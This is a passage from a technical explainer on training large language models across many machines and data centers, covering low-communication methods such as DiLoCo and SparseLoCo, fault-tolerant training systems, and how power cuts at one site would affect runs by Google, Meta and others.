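|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged | 4,418 terabytes | 11 terabytes |
| Estimated time with a 1-gigabit connection | 1,097 hours | 8.75 hours |
| Estimated time with unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 hours | 6.75 hours |
| Loss | 2.45 | 2.45 |

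The 400-fold reduction in data sent comes from synchronizing 100 times less often and sending a quarter as many bits each time. Benchmark scores were slightly higher than with ordinary training on two tests and about two points lower on the third. In a simulation with 100 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo kept the chips busy 95 percent of the time with a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, which is a business internet speed, while ordinary training needed about 300 gigabits per second. But the training experiments used only two replicas, the number at which DiLoCo reduces model quality least.

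The three changes may also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes a test of delayed merging alone, without fragments, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training broke down after about 900 steps with a five-step delay, and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. Merging a few layers at a time apparently keeps each correction small enough that it doesn't destabilize training.

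### Sending only the largest changes

Quantization shortens every number in an update, while sparsification leaves most of them out. For example, a site might send only the largest 3 percent of its changes, on the theory that the rest matter little. When Douillard and colleagues tried sparsification with Streaming DiLoCo, the loss rose noticeably, especially when they chose the numbers at random.

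The usual remedy is error feedback, in which each site stores what it has not sent and adds it to the next update. Suppose a site can send only one number per round, and three weights have changed by 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. It sends 0.50 and stores the other two. In the next round the changes are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The site multiplies its stored values by 0.95, so that they slowly fade, and then adds them to the new changes, which gives 0.20, 0.385 and 0.195. It now sends 0.385, for the second weight. Without error feedback it would have sent the first weight's change again and lost the progress on the second.

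DeMo, a method from the company Nous Research, uses error feedback but synchronizes after every step. SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues developed at the company Covenant AI and several Montreal universities and institutes, combines it with DiLoCo's long intervals. In the notation used earlier, with e for the stored values of replica i:

e = 0.95 × old e + Δᵢ

sent = the largest values of e, in 2 bits each

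new e = e − sent

The sites average what they receive and subtract a multiple of that average from the shared weights. SparseLoCo divides each table of weights into blocks of 64 by 64 and picks the largest values within each block, so a site can tell the others which positions it has chosen using only a few bits for each.

SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, but its stored values have much the same effect because they also carry movement over from earlier rounds. In ordinary DiLoCo, Sarfi and colleagues found that removing momentum raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. Adding sparsification to DiLoCo while keeping the momentum worked badly, even with error feedback. They suspect that the momentum kept amplifying the few large values that were sent.

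They tested the methods on a model with 512 million weights, 10 billion tokens and eight replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronized every 15 steps.

| Method | Share of numbers sent | Synchronizations | Total sent per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
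| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

At the better setting, SparseLoCo's loss was within 0.01 of ordinary training's, and it sent almost 900 times less data. Choosing which numbers to send was essential, since sending a random 3.12 percent gave a loss of 2.98. Two bits per number worked as well as 32, but one bit raised the loss to 4.79, so Reddy's success with a one-bit code on a much smaller model seems a poor guide to larger models.

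Compression helps much less with the rise in loss from adding replicas. With 50 steps between synchronizations, SparseLoCo's best loss rose from 2.78 with 8 replicas to 2.88 with 32. That is better than DiLoCo's 2.93, but by the earlier conversion it still means about four times the computing of ordinary training. At 2 billion weights and 16 replicas, the losses were 2.34 for ordinary training, 2.36 for SparseLoCo and 2.37 for DiLoCo. At that size, SparseLoCo's main benefit over DiLoCo is reduced traffic.

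### Reducing the interference between replicas

The traditional explanation for the replica penalty is that replicas drift apart between synchronizations. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, point to a problem that arises in the first step, before any drift. AdamW rescales each gradient by its recent size, and under DiLoCo each replica does this before its update is averaged with the others.

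In a simplified example, one replica calculates a gradient of 3 for some weight and another calculates −1. Ordinary training averages them to 1 and takes a normal step. If each replica first rescales its gradient to a size of one, they become 1 and −1 and cancel. This happens more often when gradients are noisier, and adding replicas makes them noisier because each replica processes less text.

Belilovsky and colleagues tested several replacements for AdamW with 8 to 96 replicas. The methods that worked best kept the noise in an update about equal in all directions when the replicas averaged their results. With 96 replicas, two of these methods, SOAP and SPlus, had a penalty relative to ordinary training that was up to 6 percentage points smaller than that of earlier approaches. Adjusting AdamW solves part of the problem with much less computation. When each step contains less text, AdamW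 can average the size of past gradients over more steps to get a steadier estimate.

MuLoCo, from 2025, was an earlier attempt in this direction. It replaces AdamW with Muon, a training method that treats an update as a combination of independent patterns and gives them all the same strength. Horoi and colleagues' method, IsoLoCo, applies a similar operation later in the round, after the sites have averaged their outer gradients. It gives every pattern in the average the same strength so that a few dominant ones don't drown out the rest. With 128 replicas of the 178-million-weight model, IsoLoCo cut the penalty from 16.5 to 9.7 percent. That is equivalent to using between 6 and 7 times as much compute as ordinary training, down from about 22 times. IsoLoCo matched or beat MuLoCo at high replica counts with less extra calculation, and the two together did best from 32 replicas upward.

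These are large improvements, but the 128-replica result comes from a very small model, and Horoi and colleagues tested models of at most a billion weights. The papers on MuLoCo, IsoLoCo, SparseLoCo and the choice of inner optimizer also share two authors, Benjamin Thérien and Eugene Belilovsky, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) let each replica alternate between two versions of the model. While the update for one version is in transit, the replica trains the other, so the chips never have to wait and no correction arrives late. In tests with up to half a billion weights and 16 replicas, LACCO had a lower loss than other methods that communicate during a whole round of training. In *AutoLoCo*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lengthen the interval between synchronizations when the replicas are still moving in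 similar directions, which tends to happen late in training as the steps get smaller. Their method needed 27 percent fewer synchronizations than DiLoCo, but the only model they trained from scratch had 215 million weights. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* got results close to DiLoCo's with 30 inner steps, even though each replica exchanged updates with only one or two others per round. Such a network doesn't need a central site that merges all the updates and whose loss would stop the run.

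Few experiments compare infrequent synchronization with ordinary training at larger sizes, because researchers have to pay to train the same model twice. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a fault-tolerant variant with eight replicas did as well as ordinary training on benchmarks at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. The 10-billion-weight models trained by Charles and colleagues each took about 10^22 FLOP, about 1/8,000 of the compute used for a recent frontier model. Covenant AI has since used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, but Sarfi and colleagues considered an ordinary run on the same text too expensive, so the penalty from using SparseLoCo at that size is unknown.

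## Tests of training when machines or whole sites drop out

A blackout at one site can stop a training run divided among several sites if the chips at each site need results from all the others. But chips break so often in large data centers that engineers have built systems that keep training on whatever machines remain. Tests of these systems are the best evidence on how losing a site would affect a run, although most of them simulate broken chips rather than blackouts.

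### Why one failure stops ordinary training

In ordinary data parallelism, no replica can update its weights until all the others have sent their gradients. If one chip breaks, its replica is missing part of the model, and this can hold up the whole run. Operators usually stop every chip, replace the broken machine, reconnect the cluster and reload the last checkpoint.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 this way on about 16,000 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty or suspect hardware caused 78 percent of them. Recovery was mostly automatic, and the chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the time lost to saving checkpoints and recovering from failures at about 2.1 percent, assuming a checkpoint every four minutes. Three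 of the 419 interruptions were caused by power supplies inside individual servers, so the list is weak evidence about what happens when a whole building loses power.

Training runs on more chips fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a run on 100,000 of Meta's chips would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart. If each restart took the full 10 minutes, 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, would go to training. Reconnecting the chips, which is one part of a restart, takes about 200 seconds for 98,000 chips, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000.

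### Removing one replica from 98,000 chips

Salpekar and colleagues built a system that, when a chip breaks, restarts only the replica containing it while the others continue. They tested it by training a model with several trillion weights on 98,000 H100s in four nearby buildings. The chips formed 12 replicas of 8,192 each, which exchanged gradients at every step, about every 20 seconds.

When the researchers shut down one whole replica, the other 11 stopped for about three minutes and then continued at their normal speed. The missing replica later rejoined by copying the current weights from the others. The others trained one more step during the copying, and the returning replica contributed a zero gradient to that step so that all 12 ended up with the same weights. Its return delayed the others by about another 100 seconds.

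Salpekar and colleagues calculate that their system would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. But they count only three minutes of stalling per failure, apparently assuming two software fixes they devised after the test. With the delays they measured, their formula gives about 72 percent.

The test removed thousands of chips at once, as a power cut would, but a cut to a whole building could remove more. If the replicas were spread evenly, each building held three, or a quarter of the computing. The researchers removed three replicas together only in tests on 256 chips, where the failures had no lasting effect on model quality. The four buildings may also share a substation, in which case one fault there could stop all 12 replicas.

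Engineers have tested much higher failure rates on a smaller scale. *Fault Tolerant Llama*, from the makers of the widely used AI software library PyTorch, describes training a model with a billion weights on 300 chips divided into 30 replicas. A script shut down a replica every 60 seconds, 1,100 times in 19 hours, and the run still trained at 81 percent efficiency. With a failure every 15 seconds on average, efficiency fell to 13 percent. At times only one replica was running, but the model kept improving.

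The PyTorch run saved no checkpoints, because a returning replica could copy its weights from a healthy one. This works only while at least one replica survives, and the engineers spared one so that it could keep records. All 300 chips were in one cluster, so a blackout there could have erased the model.

### Learners and a syncer

Exchanging gradients at every step requires fast connections. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, has DiLoCo's low traffic and also tolerates failures. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own replica. A separate program called the syncer keeps the shared weights and runs on CPUs, the ordinary processors found in any server.

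In the experiments described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's engineers divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronized one fragment per step:

1. Each learner sends the syncer a short report after every step, with the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since its last update. It continues training without waiting for a reply.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
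3. If there is time to spare, the syncer allows a grace period for slower learners.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported and merges the versions. Learners that have processed more text count for more, and a missing learner counts for nothing.
5. It applies DiLoCo's outer step to the merged fragment and sends the result to the learners, which overwrite their own versions.

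The whole exchange has to fit into two training steps, so if a step takes five seconds, the syncer has ten. If the first report arrives after one second and merging takes four, five seconds are left, and the syncer can wait for more learners during most of that time.

The engineers tested these rules by training a model with two billion weights across eight learners, using two generations of Google's chips so that some learners were much slower than others. They measured goodput, the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training, and the model's average scores on text and image tests.

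| Rule for merging | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace period | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one, with grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace period, the syncer usually merged the work of only one learner at a time, and the model performed worse. With it, the model performed about as well as when the syncer waited for every learner, and no chips sat idle.

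The weight of each learner in the merger is:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Suppose a healthy learner has processed 240,000 tokens in 24 steps, or 10,000 per step. Its weight is 240,000 × 10,000, or 2.4 billion. Another learner runs at half speed and has processed 120,000 tokens in 12 steps, so its weight is 1.2 billion. A third has lost half its chips and has processed 120,000 tokens in 24 steps, or 5,000 per step. Its weight is 0.6 billion, because gradients calculated from less text are less reliable.

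The syncer also has to handle changes in the number of learners. The engineers found that updates from different learners point in nearly unrelated directions and partly cancel when averaged. The average of eight updates is only about 35 percent as long as a single update, and the average of 16 only 25 percent. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages lengths and directions separately, which keeps the merged update about the same size however many learners take part. With 16 learners, this raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

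A learner that drops out briefly can resume with its old weights, which the syncer then replaces fragment by fragment. After a longer absence, it needs a fresh copy. It contacts the syncer, waits for the first merged fragment and notes the time stamp. It then requests a copy of a healthy learner's weights and AdamW records from the same point. While the copy is in transit, the returning learner stores any new fragments from the syncer, and it applies them once the copy arrives to catch up.

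This copy contains three numbers for every weight. For a model with 12 billion weights, at four bytes per number, that is 144 gigabytes, which takes about four minutes to send at 5 gigabits per second and ten minutes at 2. The engineers limit a recovery to 24 steps, or two minutes with five-second steps, so that the copy doesn't become too outdated. If the transfer takes longer, the other learners may have to wait. A site's return over a slow connection could therefore delay the run more than its loss did.

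### Simulated chip failures

Google's engineers simulated systems of 150,000 to 2.4 million chips in which each chip fails once a year on average. A random number of chips fail at each step, and each failure takes out the surrounding block of chips for a random length of time. They compared Decoupled DiLoCo with two kinds of ordinary training. In the basic kind, all training stops until the failed block returns. The second kind, elastic training, which Google already used for Gemini 2.5, pauses for tens of seconds to reorganize and then continues without the block.

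| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic ordinary training | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The percentages are goodput. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds, so an elastic run has barely reorganized before the next failure. With eight learners, each has 150,000 chips and a failure only every three and a half minutes. While one learner reorganizes, the other seven keep working. Goodput is therefore 88 percent, the same as for an elastic run on 150,000 chips.

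*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's summary of the research for a general audience, compares the 88 percent with the 27 percent for basic ordinary training. The 58 percent for elastic training is a fairer comparison, since a company with a million chips would be unlikely to run them without it.

The simulation also assumes a high failure rate. Llama 3.1's training record implies that each chip interrupts training about once every five or six years, and Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips implies about once every three and a half years. At Meta's estimated rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 do in the simulation. With 300,000 chips, simulated goodput was 96 percent with eight learners and 80 percent with elastic training, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 30.

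To measure the effect on quality, the engineers trained real models on far fewer chips while imposing the simulated failures. A model with five billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens using Decoupled DiLoCo at the failure rate simulated for 1.2 million chips, scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images. Decoupled DiLoCo without failures gave scores of 69.8 and 58.8, and ordinary training without failures gave 70.1 and 58.7. Results were more mixed after further training to follow instructions, when the model trained with failures scored three points lower than the ordinary one on a test of knowledge and five points higher on a test of mathematics.

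### The run across four US regions

Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights using one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West of the United States. Douillard reports that the connections between the learners carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet links between data centers can provide.

The training steps took about as long as when all eight learners were in one data center. Google reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same connections. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large ordinary run would reserve more bandwidth for it.

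Google has published step times for this model but no test scores, so its quality is unknown. The average scores in Douillard's summary, 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent for ordinary training, come from separate experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models. The Gemma model closest in size has nine billion weights. It scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 with ordinary training. The four-region run shows that training can proceed at full speed over such distances, but Google does not report that any region lost power or went offline during it.

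### Losing one site in eight

Unlike the simulated failures, a power cut removes all the chips at a site at once. If 1.2 million chips were divided equally among eight sites, with one learner at each, a blackout at one site would remove 150,000 chips. The whole simulated system would take six and a half weeks to lose that many.

The remaining learners can continue training, provided the syncer still works. The syncer gives the missing learner a weight of zero and merges the other seven. The run loses an eighth of its computing power and any work the missing learner had not yet shared, which is at most a few dozen steps. If the site is without power for ten hours, the run loses about an hour and a quarter of the whole system's work. If the learner never comes back, a run with 70 days left needs 80. Its share of the training text would also go unused unless engineers reassigned it to other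 learners.

In Google's tests with artificial failures, training continued after entire learners dropped out, and they later rejoined, according to the company's summary. In another experiment, the engineers trained a two-billion-weight model on four permanent learners and added up to 12 more at intervals, as if borrowing chips that were idle at night. Each time the borrowed learners left, the run lost three-quarters of its computing power. The final model scored 60.7 on text and 46.1 on images, compared with 60.6 and 46.2 for a run that used the same total computation on four learners throughout. Scheduled departures are less disruptive than a blackout, but the result suggests that losing several sites together need not damage the model.

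Elastic ordinary training could also survive the loss of one site in eight. It would pause to reorganize, then continue with seven-eighths of its chips, much as Meta's run continued with 11 of 12 replicas. The gap between 88 and 58 percent comes from a failure every 26 seconds, whereas a site may go years without a blackout. For power cuts, the main advantage of Decoupled DiLoCo is that it makes distant sites practical. In a simulation with a five-billion-weight model and eight data centers, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

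The number of sites matters less if a power cut covers a whole region. In the four-region run, losing the West would have removed three of the eight learners, or 37.5 percent of the computing power if all the learners were equal in size. With a quorum of one, the syncer could in principle continue with a single learner, though at an eighth of the original speed.

### Losing the syncer

Google's paper describes the syncer as split into shards, one for each learner, but doesn't state where the shards were during the four-region run. Their location determines what a power cut would do.

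If all the shards are at one site, a blackout there disables the syncer. Learners elsewhere would keep training because they don't wait for the syncer, but their replicas would drift apart with nothing to merge them. The run also couldn't finish, since only the syncer advances the step count that determines when learners stop. A short interruption might do little harm. In the original DiLoCo experiments, replicas trained for 500 steps between synchronizations, or about 40 minutes at five seconds per step. After a long interruption, engineers would have to start a new syncer from a checkpoint.

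Placing one shard beside each learner could make training more vulnerable to a power cut. The design assumes that when a learner fails, its shard keeps running and takes part in the merger with a weight of zero, but a blackout would stop both. The exchange that merges each fragment would then be missing a shard, and the paper gives no procedure for replacing it. A cut at any of the eight sites could therefore halt the merging until engineers intervened.

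A syncer at a ninth site, away from all the learners, would survive a blackout at any learner's site but would still be a single point of failure. Duplicating it should be fairly cheap, because the shared weights and momentum for a model with 12 billion weights take up about 96 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server. A company could keep an up-to-date spare in another region, along with copies of the checkpoints.

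The other systems depend on coordinators too. Meta's system uses a consensus service to determine which replicas are healthy, and PyTorch's uses a program called Lighthouse, which ran on the cluster's main server. Google's learners and syncer also rely on Pathways, the company's software for assigning chips and moving data. The published tests removed replicas or learners but left these services running, so they support the claim that a run can survive losing a site full of chips, but not a site that hosts one of these services.

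### SWARM and machines that hold only part of a model

In all these systems, each replica must be able to hold the whole model. Ryabinin and colleagues introduced SWARM in 2023 for weaker, less reliable machines that each hold only one pipeline stage. Several machines hold identical copies of each stage. A program called a trainer sends each small batch to a machine in the first stage, then to one in the second, and so on, choosing faster machines more often. If a machine doesn't respond, the trainer sends the batch to another in the same stage and avoids the unresponsive machine for a few minutes.

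A stage that loses more machines than the others slows down the whole pipeline. Every five minutes, SWARM therefore moves a machine from the least busy stage to the busiest, where it downloads that stage's weights from its neighbors. The participants jointly maintain a directory of which machines serve which stage, without a central syncer, and many of them can run trainers.

Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment. The model had a billion weights but reused its layers, so it required as much computation as one with 13 billion. Over about four weeks, it learned about as much per step as a model trained conventionally on 128 more powerful chips. The researchers then simulated the run with and without rebalancing, using 32 hours of records of machines joining and leaving. By the last hour, the pipeline ran at 45 percent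 of the best possible speed without rebalancing and 89 percent with it. Machines also joined and left during later public runs such as Pluralis-8B.

SWARM can continue as long as every stage has at least one working machine and at least one trainer is running. This requirement is easy to meet when failures are random. If 27 machines serve three stages, nine to a stage, and nine machines fail at random, the chance of losing a whole stage is about one in 1.6 million.

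The effect of a power cut depends on where the machines are. Suppose the 27 machines are at three sites. If each site has three machines from every stage, a blackout at one site leaves six machines per stage, and the run continues at about two-thirds of its speed. If all nine machines for the second stage are at one site, a blackout there stops the run until engineers restore that stage from a checkpoint, even though the other 18 machines still have power. SWARM moves machines between stages according to how busy each stage is, without considering location. The simulation of churn chose at random which stage lost each machine. To protect against blackouts, SWARM's operators would have to add a rule that keeps copies of every stage at several sites.

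## How companies train one model across several data centers

Google has trained models across several data centers since 2023, and OpenAI and Meta later split training runs among several clusters or buildings. Their engineers have described in some detail how they divide the work, but they rarely say where the machines are. The same methods can link two buildings on one campus or two campuses in different states, and a single power cut would affect those two arrangements very differently.

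### What Google and OpenAI have disclosed

Google trained PaLM 2, its flagship model of early 2023, in a single facility, according to the trade publication DCD. It trained Gemini Ultra, announced that December, on its own AI chips, called TPUs, in several data centers. According to *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), the chips were grouped into SuperPods of 4,096. The chips in each SuperPod split the model among themselves, while the SuperPods used data parallelism and synchronized at every step over Google's own network.

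Every SuperPod therefore held a full copy of the model. When hardware failed, the run recovered from an intact copy in memory instead of loading a checkpoint from disk. Google credits this with raising goodput on its largest training job from 85 to 97 percent.

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that Gemini Ultra was trained at "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites" but did not say how many. He said Google distributes training partly so a run can withstand "power issues or other things" at one location, and partly because space and electricity limit how many machines fit in one place.

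But a single program directed the entire run. If it ran in one of the data centers, a blackout there would probably have stopped the chips everywhere until engineers restarted the program elsewhere. The paper doesn't give the program's location.

Google used much the same arrangement for Gemini 2.5, with several groups of 8,960 newer chips in "multiple datacenters", according to the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. After most failures, elastic training let the run drop the affected block of chips and continue at about 97 percent of normal speed, so one block was probably only about 3 percent of the run. Without elastic training, each failure would have meant a wait of ten minutes or more for replacement machines. A blackout at a whole data center would have removed many blocks at once, and Google does not describe such a loss.

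*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a goodput of 93 percent for the Gemini 2.5 run and compares it with 97 percent for the first Gemini. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because the 93 percent covers all the time the chips spent calculating, and about 4.5 percent of the steps were repeats or rollbacks while engineers fixed problems with the model. Excluding those steps gives about 89 percent. Google attributes the time the chips were not calculating to hardware failures and recovery, not to the distance between data centers.

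That distance may have been short. Epoch AI describes the Gemini 2.5 locations as "nearby datacenter buildings", while Google's papers don't state the distance or the number of sites. If the buildings were close together, a single substation may have supplied all of them.

OpenAI has disclosed even less about GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. The main evidence is a video in which its engineers discuss the training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, transcribes parts of the video. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says the company had to use "multicluster training" because the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster". A cluster is a group of closely connected machines, so two clusters could be in different states or in the same building, and the transcribed remarks don't specify which. Tootoonchian also says that the next tenfold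 increase in scale would require better fault tolerance, because the existing system was already at the edge of what the staff could keep running.

Google's more recent model cards, the short documents that accompany a release, are also less informative than its 2023 paper. The hardware passages in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* state that the models were trained on TPUs and that training can be spread over many of them, but don't mention data centers. This omission isn't evidence that Google has gone back to training at single sites.

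To work out what one power cut would have removed from any of these runs, an outsider would need to know how many chips were at each site, which substations supplied them, and where the controlling program ran and the checkpoints were stored. None of these documents provides that information.

### Campuses up to tens of kilometers apart

Network engineers use the term "scale-across" for linking separate buildings or campuses into one training cluster. Meta has published the most detail about how it does this. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and, since Llama 4, has run training jobs on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings.

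Meta keeps the most demanding traffic over the shortest distances. Chips that split individual layers stay within one zone of a building. Pipeline stages can be in different zones, and only data parallelism crosses between buildings, so just 11.3 percent of the traffic travels between them. The chips could together send about three to eight times as much data as the links between buildings can carry. Meta hides most of the delay by sending the gradient for one layer while the chips calculate the gradient for the next.

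These buildings were almost certainly no more than 17 kilometers apart. Li and colleagues do not give the distance, but they report that 99% of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, and light travels 17 kilometers through fiber in that time. The buildings could be on separate substations, but one local blackout could still cut power to all of them.

How Meta stores the weights affects what would happen if one building lost power. In the system that Li and colleagues describe, each chip stores only a small part of the weights and fetches the rest from other chips just before it needs them, and some of that traffic crosses between buildings. A building may therefore not have a complete copy of the model in memory, even though the buildings use data parallelism, and a blackout at one could force the others to reload a checkpoint. Meta is also considering a variant in which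 each group of chips keeps a full copy and only gradients travel between buildings. This would mainly reduce traffic, but it would also leave the surviving buildings with a whole model. Salpekar and colleagues used a similar arrangement when they removed one of 12 replicas from a run on 98,000 chips.

Smaller companies can now buy such links as a product. In October 2026, the cloud company WhiteFiber launched Continuum, which joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart so that customers can use them as one cluster. It runs over 12 strands of dark fiber, which is fiber leased without any equipment attached (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Lagonsin presents it as a response to shortages of power, land and permits for large campuses.

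WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), from the company that supplies the storage, reports that the link has a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second and a round-trip latency of 0.9 milliseconds. Light needs 0.83 milliseconds to travel 83 kilometers and back, so the equipment adds very little. At that bandwidth and 16 bits per weight, one site could send the other the gradient of a model the size of DeepSeek v3 in about 0.08 seconds, well under the 1.8 seconds that would slow a 100-day run by 5 percent. So ordinary training, which exchanges gradients after every batch, should work at this distance without DiLoCo or compression. But these figures come from a supplier advertising the system, and they describe the network rather than a completed training run. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*, a case study by the company that supplies the network, also presents the two data centers as one logical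 cluster.

WEKA also promotes the system's "active/active resilience", meaning both sites run all the time instead of one staying idle as a backup. This helps a customer running many separate jobs, since the jobs at one site can continue when the other fails. A single training job that spans both sites could survive such a failure only if each site had a full copy of the model and the software could continue with half the chips.

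### Links between distant regions

Sites hundreds of kilometers apart are much less likely to lose power together. Li and colleagues write that Meta wants to train future models on millions of chips, which need so much electricity that it must spread them over several regions. They use "region" to mean a group of data centers, so two regions could still be on the same electrical grid. They expect the regions to be more than 200 kilometers apart, with latencies of up to several milliseconds.

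For now, Meta is studying such distances on test equipment. Engineers connected several clusters of H100s through spools of fiber up to 500 kilometers long, which reproduce the delay of a real route without moving the machines. They also switched off up to 44 of the 48 links between two clusters to imitate a low-capacity connection. The tests show how distance affects speed, but not how a blackout would affect training, because the spools don't put the clusters on separate power supplies.

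One of their findings could make future runs more vulnerable to a power cut. For dense models, which use all their weights for every token, data parallelism between distant buildings generally worked better than dividing the layers between them. But many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Doubling the number of experts nearly doubles the gradient that the sites have to exchange under data parallelism, but doesn't increase the data that passes from one layer to the next. With enough experts, putting different layers in different buildings becomes faster than data parallelism.

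With that arrangement, a blackout at one building would stop the run until another building loaded the missing layers from a checkpoint. The fastest layout can therefore differ from the one that best survives a power cut. Li and colleagues built software that searches for the fastest layout, and in tests and simulations it sped up training by as much as 65 percent compared with Meta's production settings. The software is designed to minimize the time per step, not to keep training going after the loss of a building.

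Meta's engineers also used only methods that don't change the results of training, which ruled out DiLoCo and lossy compression. They didn't want to complicate the model developers' work. Large companies can afford fiber fast enough to avoid both methods, but a network of small owners usually can't.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in May 2025, using a method similar to Google's. The delay of about 5 milliseconds between the sites adds little to a training step that lasts several seconds.

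Microsoft is building permanent links of this length "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions", according to a company statement quoted by Epoch AI. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin to a second Fairwater site near Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometers away in a straight line. No substation failure or local blackout could cut power to both, but a failure of the entire eastern US grid could, because both sites are on it. The statement quoted by Epoch AI doesn't name any model that Microsoft or a customer has trained across the two sites.

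Network suppliers expect demand for connections between data centers to grow. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing scale-across networking, which links data centers in different regions, because the largest clusters are outgrowing the power and cooling available at one data center.

### Core Automation's run across 9,000 miles

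In November 2026, Core Automation trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion weights on two clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart. The link between them carried 25 gigabits per second, less than 1/5,000 of WhiteFiber's bandwidth.

A signal takes at least 72 milliseconds to cross that distance through fiber, but bandwidth would be the greater problem for ordinary training. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is 512 gigabits. Sending it would take about 20 seconds, even if the link could carry 25 gigabits per second in both directions at once. If the chips took five seconds to process each batch and then synchronized, they would spend four-fifths of the time waiting. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because each token uses only some of the weights while the gradient covers all of them, so the chips do less arithmetic for every number they send.

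The methods from the DiLoCo experiments would make the same link more than adequate. If the clusters synchronized once every 100 steps and sent four bits per weight, they would need about five seconds of transfer for every 500 seconds of calculation, and most of the transfer could happen while they kept calculating.

The two clusters are more than a third of the way around the Earth from each other, so no regional blackout could affect both. If each held a complete replica, either could in principle have continued alone, at about half the speed if they were equal in size. The model is small by current standards, with about a twentieth as many weights as DeepSeek v3. But it is larger than the 12-billion-weight model that Google trained across four US regions with Decoupled DiLoCo, and the clusters were much farther apart.

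### Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run

Epoch AI's 2025 design for a ring of sites in the eastern United States describes a training run of several gigawatts over separate grid connections in more detail than any company has. The design and its cost estimate both use 23 sites, although the article's subtitle refers to "a dozen sites".

The gas power plants beside the sites are spread from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia, and each has 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of the electricity it could in a year because it runs mainly when demand peaks. Together, the plants could power 51,000 racks holding 3.7 million chips. Neighboring sites on the ring would be about 200 kilometers apart on average.

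Each site would hold a copy of the model and process a share of every batch proportional to its computing power. The sites would then pass their gradients around the ring in both directions. A 100-day run would need 1.8 million of these exchanges. If the chips sat idle during each exchange, training would take at most five days longer than at a single site. Overlapping the exchanges with computation would reduce the delay.

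Burying the cable would cost about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber another $6,700, or roughly $290 million in total. Switches at the 23 sites would bring the cost of the network to $410 million. Epoch AI puts the buildings at $90 billion and the racks at more than $150 billion, so the network would account for less than 0.2 percent of the combined cost. Even a network ten times as expensive would hardly affect the decision to build.

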